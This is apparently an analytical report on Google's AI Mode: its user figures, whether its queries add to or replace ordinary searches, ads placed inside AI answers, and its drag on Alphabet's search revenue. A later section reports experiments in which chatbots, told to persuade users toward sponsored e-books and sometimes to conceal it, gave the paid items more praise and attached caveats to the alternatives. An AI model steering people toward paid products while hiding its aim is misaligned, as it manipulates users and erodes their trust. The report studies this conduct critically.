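The claim that a billion people have switched to AI Mode is much harder to defend. Many of them may have encountered it through a follow-up box, and all of them could still do most of their searching in the ordinary way. The panel suggests that people in general still do so on desktop computers in the US and Europe. The monthly figure also doesn't show that people use AI Mode daily. The only daily figure, 75 million, is more than a year old, and even if it has since quadrupled, most monthly users would still not use AI Mode on a typical day.

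The 0.13% is a share of visits, not people, so it doesn't mean that only about one American in 800 uses AI Mode. A small share of visits can come from a large number of people who each use it occasionally.

Google could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing AI Mode's daily and monthly users for the same month, along with the share of users who reached it only through an AI Overview.

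## Whether AI Mode adds searches or replaces them

An incremental query is a search that somebody would not have made on Google without a feature such as AI Mode. A displaced query is one that somebody makes in AI Mode instead of in ordinary Google Search. Suppose a woman asks AI Mode to plan three days in Lisbon. Her query is displaced if she would otherwise have typed "things to do in Lisbon" into ordinary Google Search, and incremental if she would have bought a guidebook or asked ChatGPT, although in the ChatGPT case the query is new only to Google.

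Her query is worded the same in every case, so Google cannot classify it without estimating what she would have done without AI Mode. AI Mode could even reduce the number of searches, because query fan-out does the work of five searches she might once have typed herself. The table below uses invented numbers for one person's monthly searches.

| Situation | Ordinary searches | AI Mode queries | Total |
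|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Mode | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI Mode mostly adds searches | 97 | 10 | 107 |
| Each AI Mode query replaces one search | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Each AI Mode query replaces two searches | 80 | 10 | 90 |

AI Mode receives ten queries in each of the last three rows, so its usage figures cannot show which row is most accurate.

### How Americans use AI Mode

Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S*, whose findings Mohan summarized in May 2026, is the fullest account of what people do in AI Mode. The average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional one, and more than one in six use voice, images or video. Follow-up queries have increased by more than 40% a month on average. Over six months, planning queries, such as those for schedules, exercise plans and restaurants, grew 80% faster than AI Mode queries overall. Requests to create images have more than tripled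 since the start of 2026. According to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Pichai said in October that one in five AI Mode searches involved voice, images or documents. That figure is hard to compare with the one from May because it includes documents.

Some of these uses look new to Search. One of Google's sample queries is a request for five sarcastic but sweet sticky notes inviting a spouse on a date, and a list of links would not have helped much with that. Other uses seem to continue an ordinary search. Google reports that shoppers often begin in traditional Search and then click into AI Mode for more detail, so a follow-up about which stores have a tire in stock may replace the next search they would have typed.

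The length of AI Mode queries fits either explanation. A long question may be one that people didn't bother to type before, or it may combine three short searches. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, analyzed more than 400 advertisers' accounts and found no clear shift toward longer queries. That doesn't refute Google's figure, because the reports advertisers receive have gaps and the shift would be small. If a billion users each asked AI Mode ten questions a month, it would handle 2.4% of all searches, and queries three times as long would raise the overall average length by only about 5%.

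The report covers the United States, which can be home to only a minority of the billion users. Its figures on topics and keywords come from a random sample of searches made between May 2025 and April 2026. Google gives these figures as proportions or growth rates, without totals, so planning might have risen from 1% of AI Mode queries to just under 2%, or from 20% to more than 30%. Outsiders cannot check because Google does not publish this data on its public Trends website.

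### Sixteen times an unknown number

If AI Mode queries more than doubled in each of the first four quarters, as Google says, they had grown more than sixteenfold by May 2026.

A sixteenfold increase in AI Mode queries could mean growth from 1 million a day to 16 million, about 0.1% of the 13.7 billion searches Google handles daily, or from 100 million to 1.6 billion, nearly 12%. The starting level was probably low because AI Mode had only just left its trial with paying subscribers. Use of a new product can double several times before it makes much difference to a service the size of Google Search.

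Follow-ups seem to make up a growing share of AI Mode queries. For all queries, doubling every quarter is growth of about 26% a month, whereas follow-ups grew by more than 40% a month. At those rates, all queries would grow sixteenfold in a year and follow-ups 57-fold. If follow-ups were 10% of queries at the start of that year, they would be about 35% at the end, and the number of conversations would have grown between eleven- and twelvefold. Google's figures are minimums, so this is only a rough guide.

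The number of users grew too. Daily queries per US user had only doubled by February 2026, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). If total US queries had doubled three times by then, an eightfold increase, the number of daily users must have grown about fourfold. New users would then have contributed more to the growth than heavier use did.

### Google's argument that Search is expanding

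Google argues that AI Mode increases the use of Search. Its executives have said that AI features lead people to search more, that total queries are growing at their fastest rate in five years, and that most AI Mode queries are searches people would not otherwise have made.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about incremental queries, but even if that claim is true, total searches may not rise. If six out of ten AI Mode queries are incremental and each of the other four replaces three ordinary searches, Google loses twelve ordinary searches for every ten AI Mode queries, and the total falls by two.

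Google has claimed many times, without giving a number, that AI features increase use of Search. In October 2025, Alphabet told investors that AI Overviews produced "meaningful query growth", especially among younger people, and that AI Mode was already adding to total queries. Pichai said in spring 2026 that people were "coming back to Search more", and in the May report Google called its AI features "the leading reason" that queries were at an all-time high.

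An all-time high is weak evidence because any service that grows steadily keeps setting records. The totals Google published in 2016 and 2025 imply average growth of roughly 11% a year before AI Mode existed. According to AI CERTs, Datos and SparkToro found that US desktop searches per searcher fell by 20% during 2025, which is some evidence against the idea that AI features were bringing the same people back more often. The total could still have risen if more people were searching, or if they had moved to their phones.

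Pichai reported the five-year record in his remarks on the third quarter of 2026. He gave no growth rate or total, and Alphabet did not break the growth down by feature, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*. "Fastest in five years" could mean that growth rose from 5% to 6% or from 5% to 15%. In Google's favor, the comparison was demanding because Alphabet had also reported faster query growth in the third quarter of 2025.

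AI Mode could explain much of that record only if people used it fairly often. If a billion users each asked ten questions a month, and 60% of these were searches they wouldn't otherwise have made, AI Mode would add about 1.4% to Google's searches. At one question a month each, it would add 0.14%, which would hardly be visible in the total.

### Other reasons for the growth

The men's football World Cup ran from 11 June to 19 July 2026, so its last 19 days fell in the record quarter. Pichai said Search usage reached an all-time high during the tournament. If people searched 10% more than usual on those 19 days, total searches for the quarter would have been about 2% higher. There was no men's World Cup in the summer of 2025, so the full 2% would count as year-on-year growth.

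The tournament is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. The previous men's World Cup, in November and December 2022, fell within the five-year period, and queries grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than they did then.

Changes to Google's own pages could matter more. The third quarter was the first full one after Google put a follow-up box under AI Overviews worldwide and redesigned its search box. The number of queries rises when people type in the follow-up box. They may be asking a question they would otherwise have dropped, or they may be using the box to avoid scrolling back to the top of the page.

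Some of the growth may also come from visual searches. Kanchwala reports that Google now handles more than 50 billion of them a month, or more than 600 billion a year. That would equal about 12% of the 5 trillion annual searches Google reported in 2025, although it is unclear whether that total included visual searches. Some visual searches take place in AI Mode, but people were searching with their phone cameras before it existed.

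### Whether a follow-up is a new search

Google defines a follow-up query as any query after the first in the same AI Mode conversation. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and then adds "what about at 2,000 meters?" has therefore made two queries, the second of them a follow-up. If they would otherwise have typed "boil egg high altitude" into ordinary Search, the total would still have been two, and the follow-up is a displaced query. If they would have guessed instead of searching again, it is an incremental query.

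Other follow-ups have no equivalent in ordinary Search. GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console* looked for them in the search records of 155 websites from June 2025 to September 2026. Search Console counts each AI Mode follow-up as a new query without labeling it, so the study searched for wording that makes sense only in a conversation, such as "yes please" or "what about salary". Replies to the AI grew 21-fold and follow-up questions 39-fold. GSC Wizard sells a tool for analyzing this kind of data, and such queries must have been rare at the start, but the examples show that a query can now be part of a conversation with the AI.

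When AI Mode offers to continue an answer and a person types "yes please", that reply is an incremental query by the strict definition, because nobody would type it into a search engine that returned only links. But the person has only accepted an offer. If Google's total follows the same rule as Search Console, AI Mode could increase the number of queries just by asking people whether they want to know more.

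When people refine a search, Google has always counted the refinement as another search. Someone who typed "quiet restaurants Chicago" and then "quiet restaurants Chicago parking" made two searches to choose one restaurant. It would be unfair to count these refinements but leave out follow-ups in AI Mode. Comparing whole tasks, such as choosing a restaurant, would avoid the problem, but software would have to guess where one task ends and the next begins.

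### What Google compared

In October 2026 Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", as quoted in TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). He was explaining why AI Mode, whose queries then brought in less advertising revenue than ordinary ones, might earn more in future. A majority could mean 51% or 95% of queries, and the result depends heavily on what Google compared, which it does not appear to have published.

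Comparing people who use AI Mode with people who don't would probably exaggerate its effect on searching, because people who already search a lot are more likely to try a new search tool. Comparing the same people before and after they start using it can also mislead, because someone may first open AI Mode in the week they begin looking for a new apartment, when they would have searched more anyway.

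Researchers outside Google try to get around this by finding a similar group whose access did not change. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) does this for ChatGPT, using OpenAI's decision to open the chatbot's search feature to all users. The study compares 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account before the change with 429 that used Gemini but not ChatGPT. It counts their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo for 18 weeks before the change and 25 weeks after. Tests showed no sign that the two groups' search activity was already diverging before the change, which makes the comparison more credible. But the households had chosen their own chatbots, and something other than the change could still have affected one group more than the other.

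A similar study of AI Mode could use its staggered launch in 2025 to check whether total searches rose in each country soon after it arrived. Researchers would need data from phones as well as computers, and changes in search volume caused by elections, holidays and football could easily hide an effect of 1% or 2%.

### An experiment that would settle it

Google could get a much clearer answer by withholding AI Mode from people chosen at random. For several months, one group would lose every entrance to AI Mode, including the follow-up box, while the other kept them all. Both would still see AI Overviews, so that the experiment measured only AI Mode. Random selection would make the groups alike on average, and the World Cup would affect both equally. If the group with AI Mode averaged 107 searches per person a month and the other averaged 100, AI Mode would have added seven.

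Google may have already run a test like this. On 30 October 2026, a user named Len Raleigh posted that the AI Mode button had vanished from his private browsing window in Chrome. Rijo (2026) notes in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that nobody else had reported this and that Google had not commented. Even if it was a test, hiding one button in one window would not be enough, since Raleigh still had AI Mode on his other machines. Google would have to assign whole accounts to go without AI Mode on both phones and computers.

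It would also help if Google measured the results in three ways, by counting queries, conversations or runs of related searches, and the days on which each person searched. If only the number of queries rose, AI Mode would mainly have split the same searching into more pieces. If people also searched on more days, Google would have much better evidence that they were bringing it new questions.

The experiment would have to be large, because some people search hundreds of times a month and others hardly ever. Suppose the monthly totals have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, of 150 searches. Google would then need about 350,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one search a month, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. Outside researchers work on a much smaller scale. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*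 (2026) describes Agarwal and Sen's field experiment on AI Overviews, which involved 1,000 users for two weeks and found large effects on clicks. With 500 people in each group and the same variation in searches, a simple comparison of monthly totals would reliably detect only differences of about 27 searches or more.

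## How advertisements appear inside AI Mode answers

Every follow-up question gives Google another place to show an advertisement, and in October 2026 it began showing ads there in the United States. Google first had to change how it finds ads for a conversation. In ordinary Search, advertisers bid on keywords, such as "pool vacuum cleaners", and choose how closely a search has to match them. Exact match covers searches with the same meaning as the keyword, phrase match covers searches that include that meaning, and broad match covers searches Google considers related. Keywords work less well for the long questions people ask AI Mode, because a pool supplier can't list in advance every way people might describe a problem with their pool.

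### Matching a long question to an advertiser

Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, a help page for advertisers, gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. An AI Overview suggests testing the water, removing debris or vacuuming the pool. Google's software uses both the question and the overview to detect that the person might be about to buy something, then looks for ads for pool vacuum cleaners, even though only the overview mentioned vacuuming.

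This matching works only if advertisers let Google go beyond their keywords. They can use broad match or AI Max, a set of tools that finds relevant searches without keywords. In a Performance Max campaign, the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, text and images, and Google decides where to show the ads across its services. Retailers also supply a product feed, a file describing what they sell. PPC Land notes that a clothing feed with details of material and fit gives Google more to match against a long question than a feed with only names and prices.

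Until recently, Google required one of these broader methods. *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google relaxed the rule on 28 October 2026 and extended the help page to cover AI Mode. Exact and phrase match keywords now qualify when a query shows "direct commercial intent". A company that bids only on the exact keyword "pool vacuum cleaners" can therefore show its ad to somebody who types those words, but still can't reach the person with the green pool.

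Google has a commercial reason to favor the broader methods, since they make more searches available for ads. It says advertisers who use AI Max get 27% more conversions (purchases or other results they want) than those who mostly use exact and phrase match, at a similar cost. That gap may partly reflect differences between the companies that chose each method. According to PPC Land, Google planned to start automatically moving campaigns from Dynamic Search Ads, an older keywordless product, to AI Max in September 2026, so some advertisers will not have chosen it.

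Adthena, a company that monitors search advertising, analyzed 29.1 million queries for a report in April 2026. More than 60% of the ads in AI Overviews appeared on searches of three or four words, which advertisers could already reach with keywords. This figure covers AI Overviews, not AI Mode, and predates the ad formats that Google designed for longer questions.

### The auction, and what advertisers cannot see

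Ads in AI answers compete in Google's existing search auction. To appear inside an AI Overview, an ad has to win that auction and fit both the question and the overview's text. Google keeps ads out of overviews on some sensitive subjects, including alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics.

Google does not appear to have explained how far a good fit with the answer can make up for a low bid, or whether a place in the middle of an answer costs more than one at the bottom. Advertisers can't easily work this out from their own accounts. As of July 2026, Google did not let advertisers target AI Overviews, opt out of them, or see separate results for ads shown there. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes similar limits in AI Mode. US campaigns are automatically eligible, advertisers cannot withdraw from AI Mode alone, and Google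 does not report which turn of a conversation an ad appeared in.

Since May 2026, the report showing advertisers which searches triggered their ads may list what Google's AI inferred a person wanted instead of what the person typed. A company could pay for a click from someone with a green pool without learning that the conversation began with a question about algae.

### From early tests to ads in follow-up answers

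Google told advertisers in May 2025 that ads could appear in AI Mode. Its example was a small business owner who asks how to build a website and sees an ad for a website builder. It presented the tests again at an advertising event in September. Late that year Brodie Clark, a search consultant, found ads at the bottom of an AI Mode answer, labeled "sponsored" but otherwise similar to the links around them. Clark thought they were the first of their kind, but a Google spokesperson said in Engadget's *Google is testing ads in AI Mode* that the tests had been running for several months.

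Shopping ads followed on 11 February 2026. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, wrote that day that the company was "reinventing what an ad is", according to WrittenlyHub's *Google Reveals AI Mode Ads and Native Checkout in 2026 Commerce Vision*. On 20 May, Google announced two more ad formats for AI Mode and was testing them on phones and computers in the US.

The largest expansion came on 28 October. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, lists ten new countries, including India, Australia, Canada and Nigeria, with Brazil, Mexico and the UK due by the end of the year. Google already showed ads inside AI Overviews in all ten. Sood (2026) observed in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that the change would end an ad-free experience for people outside the US. In the US, Google introduced multiturn ads, which appear in answers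 to follow-up questions.

Schwartz tried these ads on 6 November by asking which foldable phone to buy. According to Rijo, AI Mode named five phones, compared them in a table, and asked whether Schwartz used an iPhone or an Android phone. A row of four ads appeared below the answer under a single "Sponsored" label. Three were for versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8, and the fourth was for an older Motorola phone that AI Mode had not recommended.

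Schwartz replied that he loved iPhones and asked whether Apple's foldable, the Duo, needed a case. AI Mode highly recommended one and listed two Apple cases at $79 and $129. Four more ads followed, including one for a $45.99 case from Vyrloom. The conversation had produced eight ads in two turns and moved from phones to accessories, partly because AI Mode had asked a question. Schwartz saw more ads on his third and fourth follow-ups. This was one person's test, and Google has published nothing about how often such ads appear.

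A single answer can also contain several ads. *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reports up to four, a number that ordinary results pages have officially allowed since 2016.

### Ads that Gemini writes for one question

The phone ads were product cards with a picture, a price and a rating. In the newer formats, Gemini writes part of the ad. The first format, Conversational Discovery ads, responds to the details of a question. *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (Google, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants their home to smell like a spa or a rainy forest without much upkeep. A company that sells scent diffusers might normally advertise its prices and range of fragrances, but for this person Gemini could write an ad about how rarely the diffuser needs refilling.

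Highlighted Answers puts an ad into a list of recommendations. If someone preparing for a trip asks AI Mode for the best language apps, one of the apps it lists could be an ad. Google says only "highly relevant, high-quality ads" qualify, but it doesn't define either condition.

Product ads had already begun to appear among AI Mode's own suggestions. In May 2026, the industry commentator Juozas Kaziukenas posted a screenshot of an answer to someone who wanted a new coffee maker. A paid product card appeared in the middle of the list, with the same layout as the unpaid cards and a small "Sponsored" tag. People can often recognize ads on an ordinary results page partly by their position, but they can't do that when ads are mixed into a list like this.

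Since February 2026, advertisers have been able to set text guidelines for the copy that Google's AI writes in AI Max and Performance Max campaigns. But both new AI Mode formats also include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", a passage about the product that Gemini writes without the advertiser's direct input.

### Offers and checkout inside the answer

Direct Offers began as a US pilot in January 2026, with brands including Chewy, Gap and L'Oreal. At first, shoppers learned that a sponsored deal was available after clicking on a product AI Mode had suggested (Tech Brew, 2026). In May, Google said the offers would appear in the answer itself.

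Under the plan Google announced in May, Gemini could combine a retailer's promotions into a bundle for a single search. A pet store might upload a discount and an offer of a free toy, along with a list of eligible products and limits on what it will give away. Gemini could then use these to build an offer for someone who asks for a bed for an old dog with sore joints. Two people who want the same bed but describe their dogs differently could receive different offers.

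The shopper may then be able to pay without leaving AI Mode if the store uses the Universal Commerce Protocol, a technical standard for AI shopping that Google launched in January 2026. Checkout in the answer is not limited to advertised deals. WrittenlyHub reported in February that people could already buy from Etsy and Wayfair in AI Mode. Google also planned to let Booking and Expedia put special offers into AI Mode's travel plans.

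In October, Google began testing another way for advertisers to supply these promotions, aimed at shoppers who seem close to buying, according to Adegbola (2026) in *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions*. Some of those shoppers would have bought the product anyway. Glenn Gabe, a search analyst, found an example of the same problem in March. After he clicked on a pair of Gap chinos in AI Mode, he saw a paid listing for them at $29 directly above an unpaid listing from Gap at the same price. If he had clicked on the ad, Gap would probably have paid for a visit it could have had for free.

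### AI-written ads in ordinary Search

Google is also using Gemini to write ads outside AI Mode. In May it announced AI-powered Shopping ads, due in the US later in 2026. When somebody searches for an espresso machine, Gemini selects an advertiser's relevant products and writes an explanation of why one may suit the shopper. Another format, Business Agent for Leads, puts a chatbot inside the ad. A student comparing universities could ask it questions and get answers based on the advertiser's website before sharing contact details. This format opened as a public trial for US advertisers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google tests new conversational ad formats in AI Mode and Search* (2026).

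Labels for this machine-written material are still changing. In April, Google tested an "AI" label on some mobile search ads, but PPC Land reported that tapping it gave no further information. In November, *Google Ads AI-Generated Summaries Above & Within Search Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) showed a test that placed an AI-written summary of all the ads above the sponsored group and another summary under each ad.

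### Whether the explainer is independent

Google says that in the explainer, Gemini "evaluates and synthesizes information" about the product, and that the result "ensures transparency and builds trust". The explainer appears inside an ad with a "Sponsored" label. It is hard to say what kind of text this is, because the usual words for it overlap:

- An advertisement is a message that appears where it does because somebody paid.
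- A recommendation is a judgment that something suits a person's needs.
- An answer is a reply to the question the person asked.

The same text can be all three. At the May event, Srinivasan told advertisers that "the best ads must be answers". Suppose Gemini wrote in the explainer for the scent diffuser that it runs for three months without a refill. That answers the request for something low-maintenance, but it is also part of an advertisement, because Gemini wrote about this diffuser only after its maker had won a place in the auction.

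Whether the explainer is also a recommendation depends on how Gemini evaluates the product. A friend who knew about home fragrance might suggest simmering cinnamon or opening a window, both of which cost almost nothing, but the explainer concerns a product that the auction has already selected. Google's announcement includes no example of an explainer that advises someone to buy something else, and it's not clear that Gemini could write one.

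"Independent" may fairly describe the wording, since the advertiser doesn't write it, but it doesn't describe the choice of product. If a newspaper published its own critic's reviews only of restaurants that had bought advertising space, each review might be honest, but readers would get a poor picture of where to eat. Google also has a financial interest in what it writes, because it typically earns money when somebody clicks on the ad.

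Readers who see the "Sponsored" label in the list of language apps can't tell whether AI Mode would have included that app without payment. If it would have, the app's maker paid for a place it could have had for free. If not, the list presents an app as one of the best even though AI Mode would otherwise have left it out. It is also unclear whether the ad replaces an unpaid recommendation or makes the list longer.

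Google says that ads do not influence the core answer. The matching process gives this some support, because the software needs the text of an answer before it can match ads to it. Kaziukenas objects, "Once ads appear mid-conversation they are influencing how users read the answer." Both claims can be true, because a paid recommendation could benefit from the credibility of the unpaid ones around it even if Google left those unchanged.

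### Whether people notice the advertising

Researchers have tested this on chatbots they built themselves, though not on AI Mode. The largest of these experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers treated a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used a search engine, and the other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

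| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

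Each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the group's average.

People chose sponsored books at similar rates with search and with the neutral chatbot, and the small difference could be due to chance. The share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although most of those who noticed it could identify the promoted books.

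The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because the researchers designed the study to detect differences of about ten points and it could easily have missed a smaller one. The groups with and without labels also took part in separate rounds about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. More than half of the people who saw the warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

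The chatbots used an average of 67 more words to describe sponsored books and were much more likely to attach warnings or reservations to the others. Conversations with more of this unequal treatment were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book, which suggests that it partly explains the chatbots' persuasiveness. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups because the researchers did not directly vary how the chatbots treated the books.

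Participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept it about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance. People seem to have minded sponsorship more after using a chatbot than after using search.

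It is hard to say which group is closest to AI Mode's users. A row of labeled product cards below an answer most resembles the neutral chatbot, where the result was only slightly above chance. An ad with its own explainer could be more like the persuasive chatbots, especially if it gives the paid product more text than the other products. There is no evidence that Google tells Gemini to disparage the alternatives. How people choose a single e-book may also not predict how they buy a refrigerator.

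An earlier experiment also found that people have difficulty noticing ads. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, with unlabeled ads woven into its replies, or with ads and a disclosure. Of those shown the disclosure, 49% still noticed no ads. People rated replies with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, while those shown the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Chatbot companies therefore have a reason to make labels easy to miss. However, the disclosure was in a corner of the screen, and a label directly above a product card may work better.

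People's reactions to an ad also depend on where it appears. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and inserted the same short ad before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. People compared the versions in pairs, which gave each position a preference score. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 would mean no preference. When the ad had no label, people preferred it late in the answer, with a score of 0.352 against 0.281 for after the answer. When it had a label, they preferred it after the answer, with 0.364 against 0.252 for late in the answer. By this measure, the row of ads under the foldable phone answer was better placed than a Highlighted Answer would be. But the inserted ads were sentences in running text, and readers may be more tolerant of a labeled item in a list.

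A label telling readers that the explainer is meant to persuade them, as well as who paid for it, may work better than the word "Sponsored" alone. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested disclosures on people in the UK who talked to a chatbot built to change their opinions. Telling them that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect, though the experiment didn't involve products.

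### Google's case for the ads

In response to concerns about labeling, Google says every ad in AI Mode is clearly marked. It has gone further on the ordinary results page, adding a larger "Sponsored results" label that stays visible as people scroll and a button that hides text ads. Google described the button as a feature of that page, where ads are grouped together. An ad in the middle of a list of language apps in an AI Mode answer would be harder to hide.

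Google also argues that the ads are useful. In October it said that people click on sponsored and unpaid product listings in AI Mode at similar rates. *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Schindler, the chief business officer, also said users find the ads relevant. Google released no figures for either claim. People might also click at similar rates because they can't tell the two kinds of listing apart. Google could test this by asking people, just after they click, whether they knew the listing was an ad. The comparison does not cover text links, and Schwartz doubted that it would hold for them.

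Google introduced the new formats with an even weaker figure, that 75% of people make faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. It comes from an Ipsos survey of 13,189 online shoppers that Google commissioned in December 2025. All of them already used AI Mode or AI Overviews for shopping, so the survey left out anyone who had tried these features and given up on them. Google cites the figure as a finding about AI Mode as a whole, and it doesn't show that ads helped anyone decide. PPC Land reported that another Google-commissioned study, with 4,773 participants, found AI Mode more helpful when shoppers can easily compare brands and stores, but unpaid listings can provide that comparison too.

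People may dislike the idea of ads in AI answers more than the ads themselves. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people, of whom two found such ads acceptable and 31 found them unacceptable. The sample was tiny, and the survey took place in April 2025, before ads in AI answers were common.

### Ads in ChatGPT and Copilot

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for users on its free and cheapest paid plans. As of May, these ads appeared below the response, labeled and visibly separated from it, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Like Google, OpenAI says ads do not influence the answers. That claim is easier for users to understand in ChatGPT because the ads come after the answer.

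Microsoft put ads into AI conversations before Google did, although Kaziukenas credited Google with being first. Microsoft's Bing chatbot already carried ads when Tang and colleagues wrote about it in 2024, and its successor, Copilot, now shows ads in its search and answer features.

Kaziukenas also thinks it is "inevitable" that OpenAI will move its ads from the bottom of the response into the answer. The results from Ai and colleagues give OpenAI a reason to keep them at the bottom. When ads were labeled, readers liked them best at the end of the answer and said they would be most likely to click them there.

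## How much AI Mode earns for Google

Google does not publish AI Mode's revenue. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports one figure for "Google Search and other", which combines ads in AI Mode with ads on ordinary results pages and in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store. But on 28 October 2026, Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode was earning less per query than ordinary Search and this had affected growth. The next day, Alphabet's shares fell further than on any other day since they began trading in 2004.

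### What one search is worth

Monetization is the advertising revenue Google earns from a search, and analysts usually compare it per query. The revenue from an average query is the product of how often ads appear, how often people click on them, and how much the advertiser pays for each click. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary Search | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that show ads | 20% | 10% |
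| Queries with ads that lead to a click on one | 10% | 8% |
| Price per click | $2 | $2 |
| Revenue per query | 4 cents | 1.6 cents |

In this example, an AI Mode query earns 40% as much as an ordinary one, mostly because ads appear half as often. Google could narrow that gap by showing more ads. If the gap came mostly from a lower price per click instead, Google would have to convince advertisers that the clicks were worth more. It isn't clear from Schindler's remark which of the three factors is responsible.

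Google probably earns a little under five cents per search on average. Search revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google's published total of five trillion searches a year works out to 1.25 trillion a quarter, which gives 5.1 cents per search. The true figure should be lower because the number of searches has grown since Google published that total, and some of the revenue comes from Gmail, Maps and Play.

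### Search revenue in 2026

Search revenue was still growing in the third quarter, but more slowly than before.

| Quarter | Growth in Search revenue from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 15% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 17% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% |

*Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that this was the second slowdown in a row. According to *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026), analysts had expected $64.85 billion, so Google fell short by $1.5 billion. Revenue was almost unchanged from the second quarter, when it was $63.27 billion, whereas it had risen by more than 4% between the same two quarters of 2025.

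Revenue growth sped up until early 2026 while AI Mode queries more than doubled every quarter, so AI Mode does not always hurt revenue growth. However, AI Mode was much smaller then, and any effect on a business of this size would have been hard to see.

### The reasons Google gave

On the October call, an analyst asked why faster query growth was not producing faster revenue growth. Schindler replied that "the strong growth in AI Mode queries had an impact" because those queries earned less. Ehsan reports that he ranked AI Mode behind his other explanations.

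He said the largest factor was exchange rates, which affect how many dollars Google's foreign revenue is worth. Retailers in the Asia-Pacific region had also suffered when the European Union ended a customs exemption for low-value parcels. Media and entertainment companies had spent heavily on ads around the World Cup in the second quarter, and their spending was returning to normal. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, added that the company was measuring its growth against a stronger period in 2025.

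Some reports left most of this out. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) quotes an article in The Register that attributes the slowdown to lower monetization in AI Mode and mentions no other cause.

*Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America analysts tried to separate the causes. They estimated that growth slowed by three percentage points from the previous quarter excluding currency changes, compared with five in dollars. They attributed most of the three points to the comparison with 2025, which was two points tougher than in the previous quarter. That leaves about one point, or somewhat under $600 million, for the retailers, the World Cup and AI combined. This remainder is rough, because a rounding error of half a point would change it by half.

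The World Cup may also have made the gap between queries and revenue look larger. People checking football scores are unlikely to click on ads, and some of the extra searches came in the third quarter, after much of the extra advertising had appeared in the second.

### Slower clicks at steady prices

Alphabet's quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission splits growth in Search revenue into clicks and prices. In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average cost per click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together, these increases match the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12).

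In the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11% and the price in dollars again rose 4%. Clicks must therefore have grown about 12% or 13% in the first half of the year, so the slowdown came from clicks rather than price.

This weakens the currency explanation somewhat. A stronger dollar reduces the dollar price of a click in Japan or Germany, but it doesn't change how many people click. If exchange rates pushed prices down in the third quarter, something else must have pushed them up by a similar amount. Google may have lost mostly cheap clicks, which would raise the average price of the rest.

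A shift to AI Mode, where ads were still uncommon, could explain the slower growth in clicks, but so could fewer ads from Asia-Pacific retailers and film studios. The filing's click figures also include Gmail, Maps and Play, with no separate figure for AI Mode.

Paid clicks per query probably fell. Paid clicks grew by 8%, while queries had been growing by about 11% a year on average even before AI Mode.

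### When a low-earning query reduces revenue

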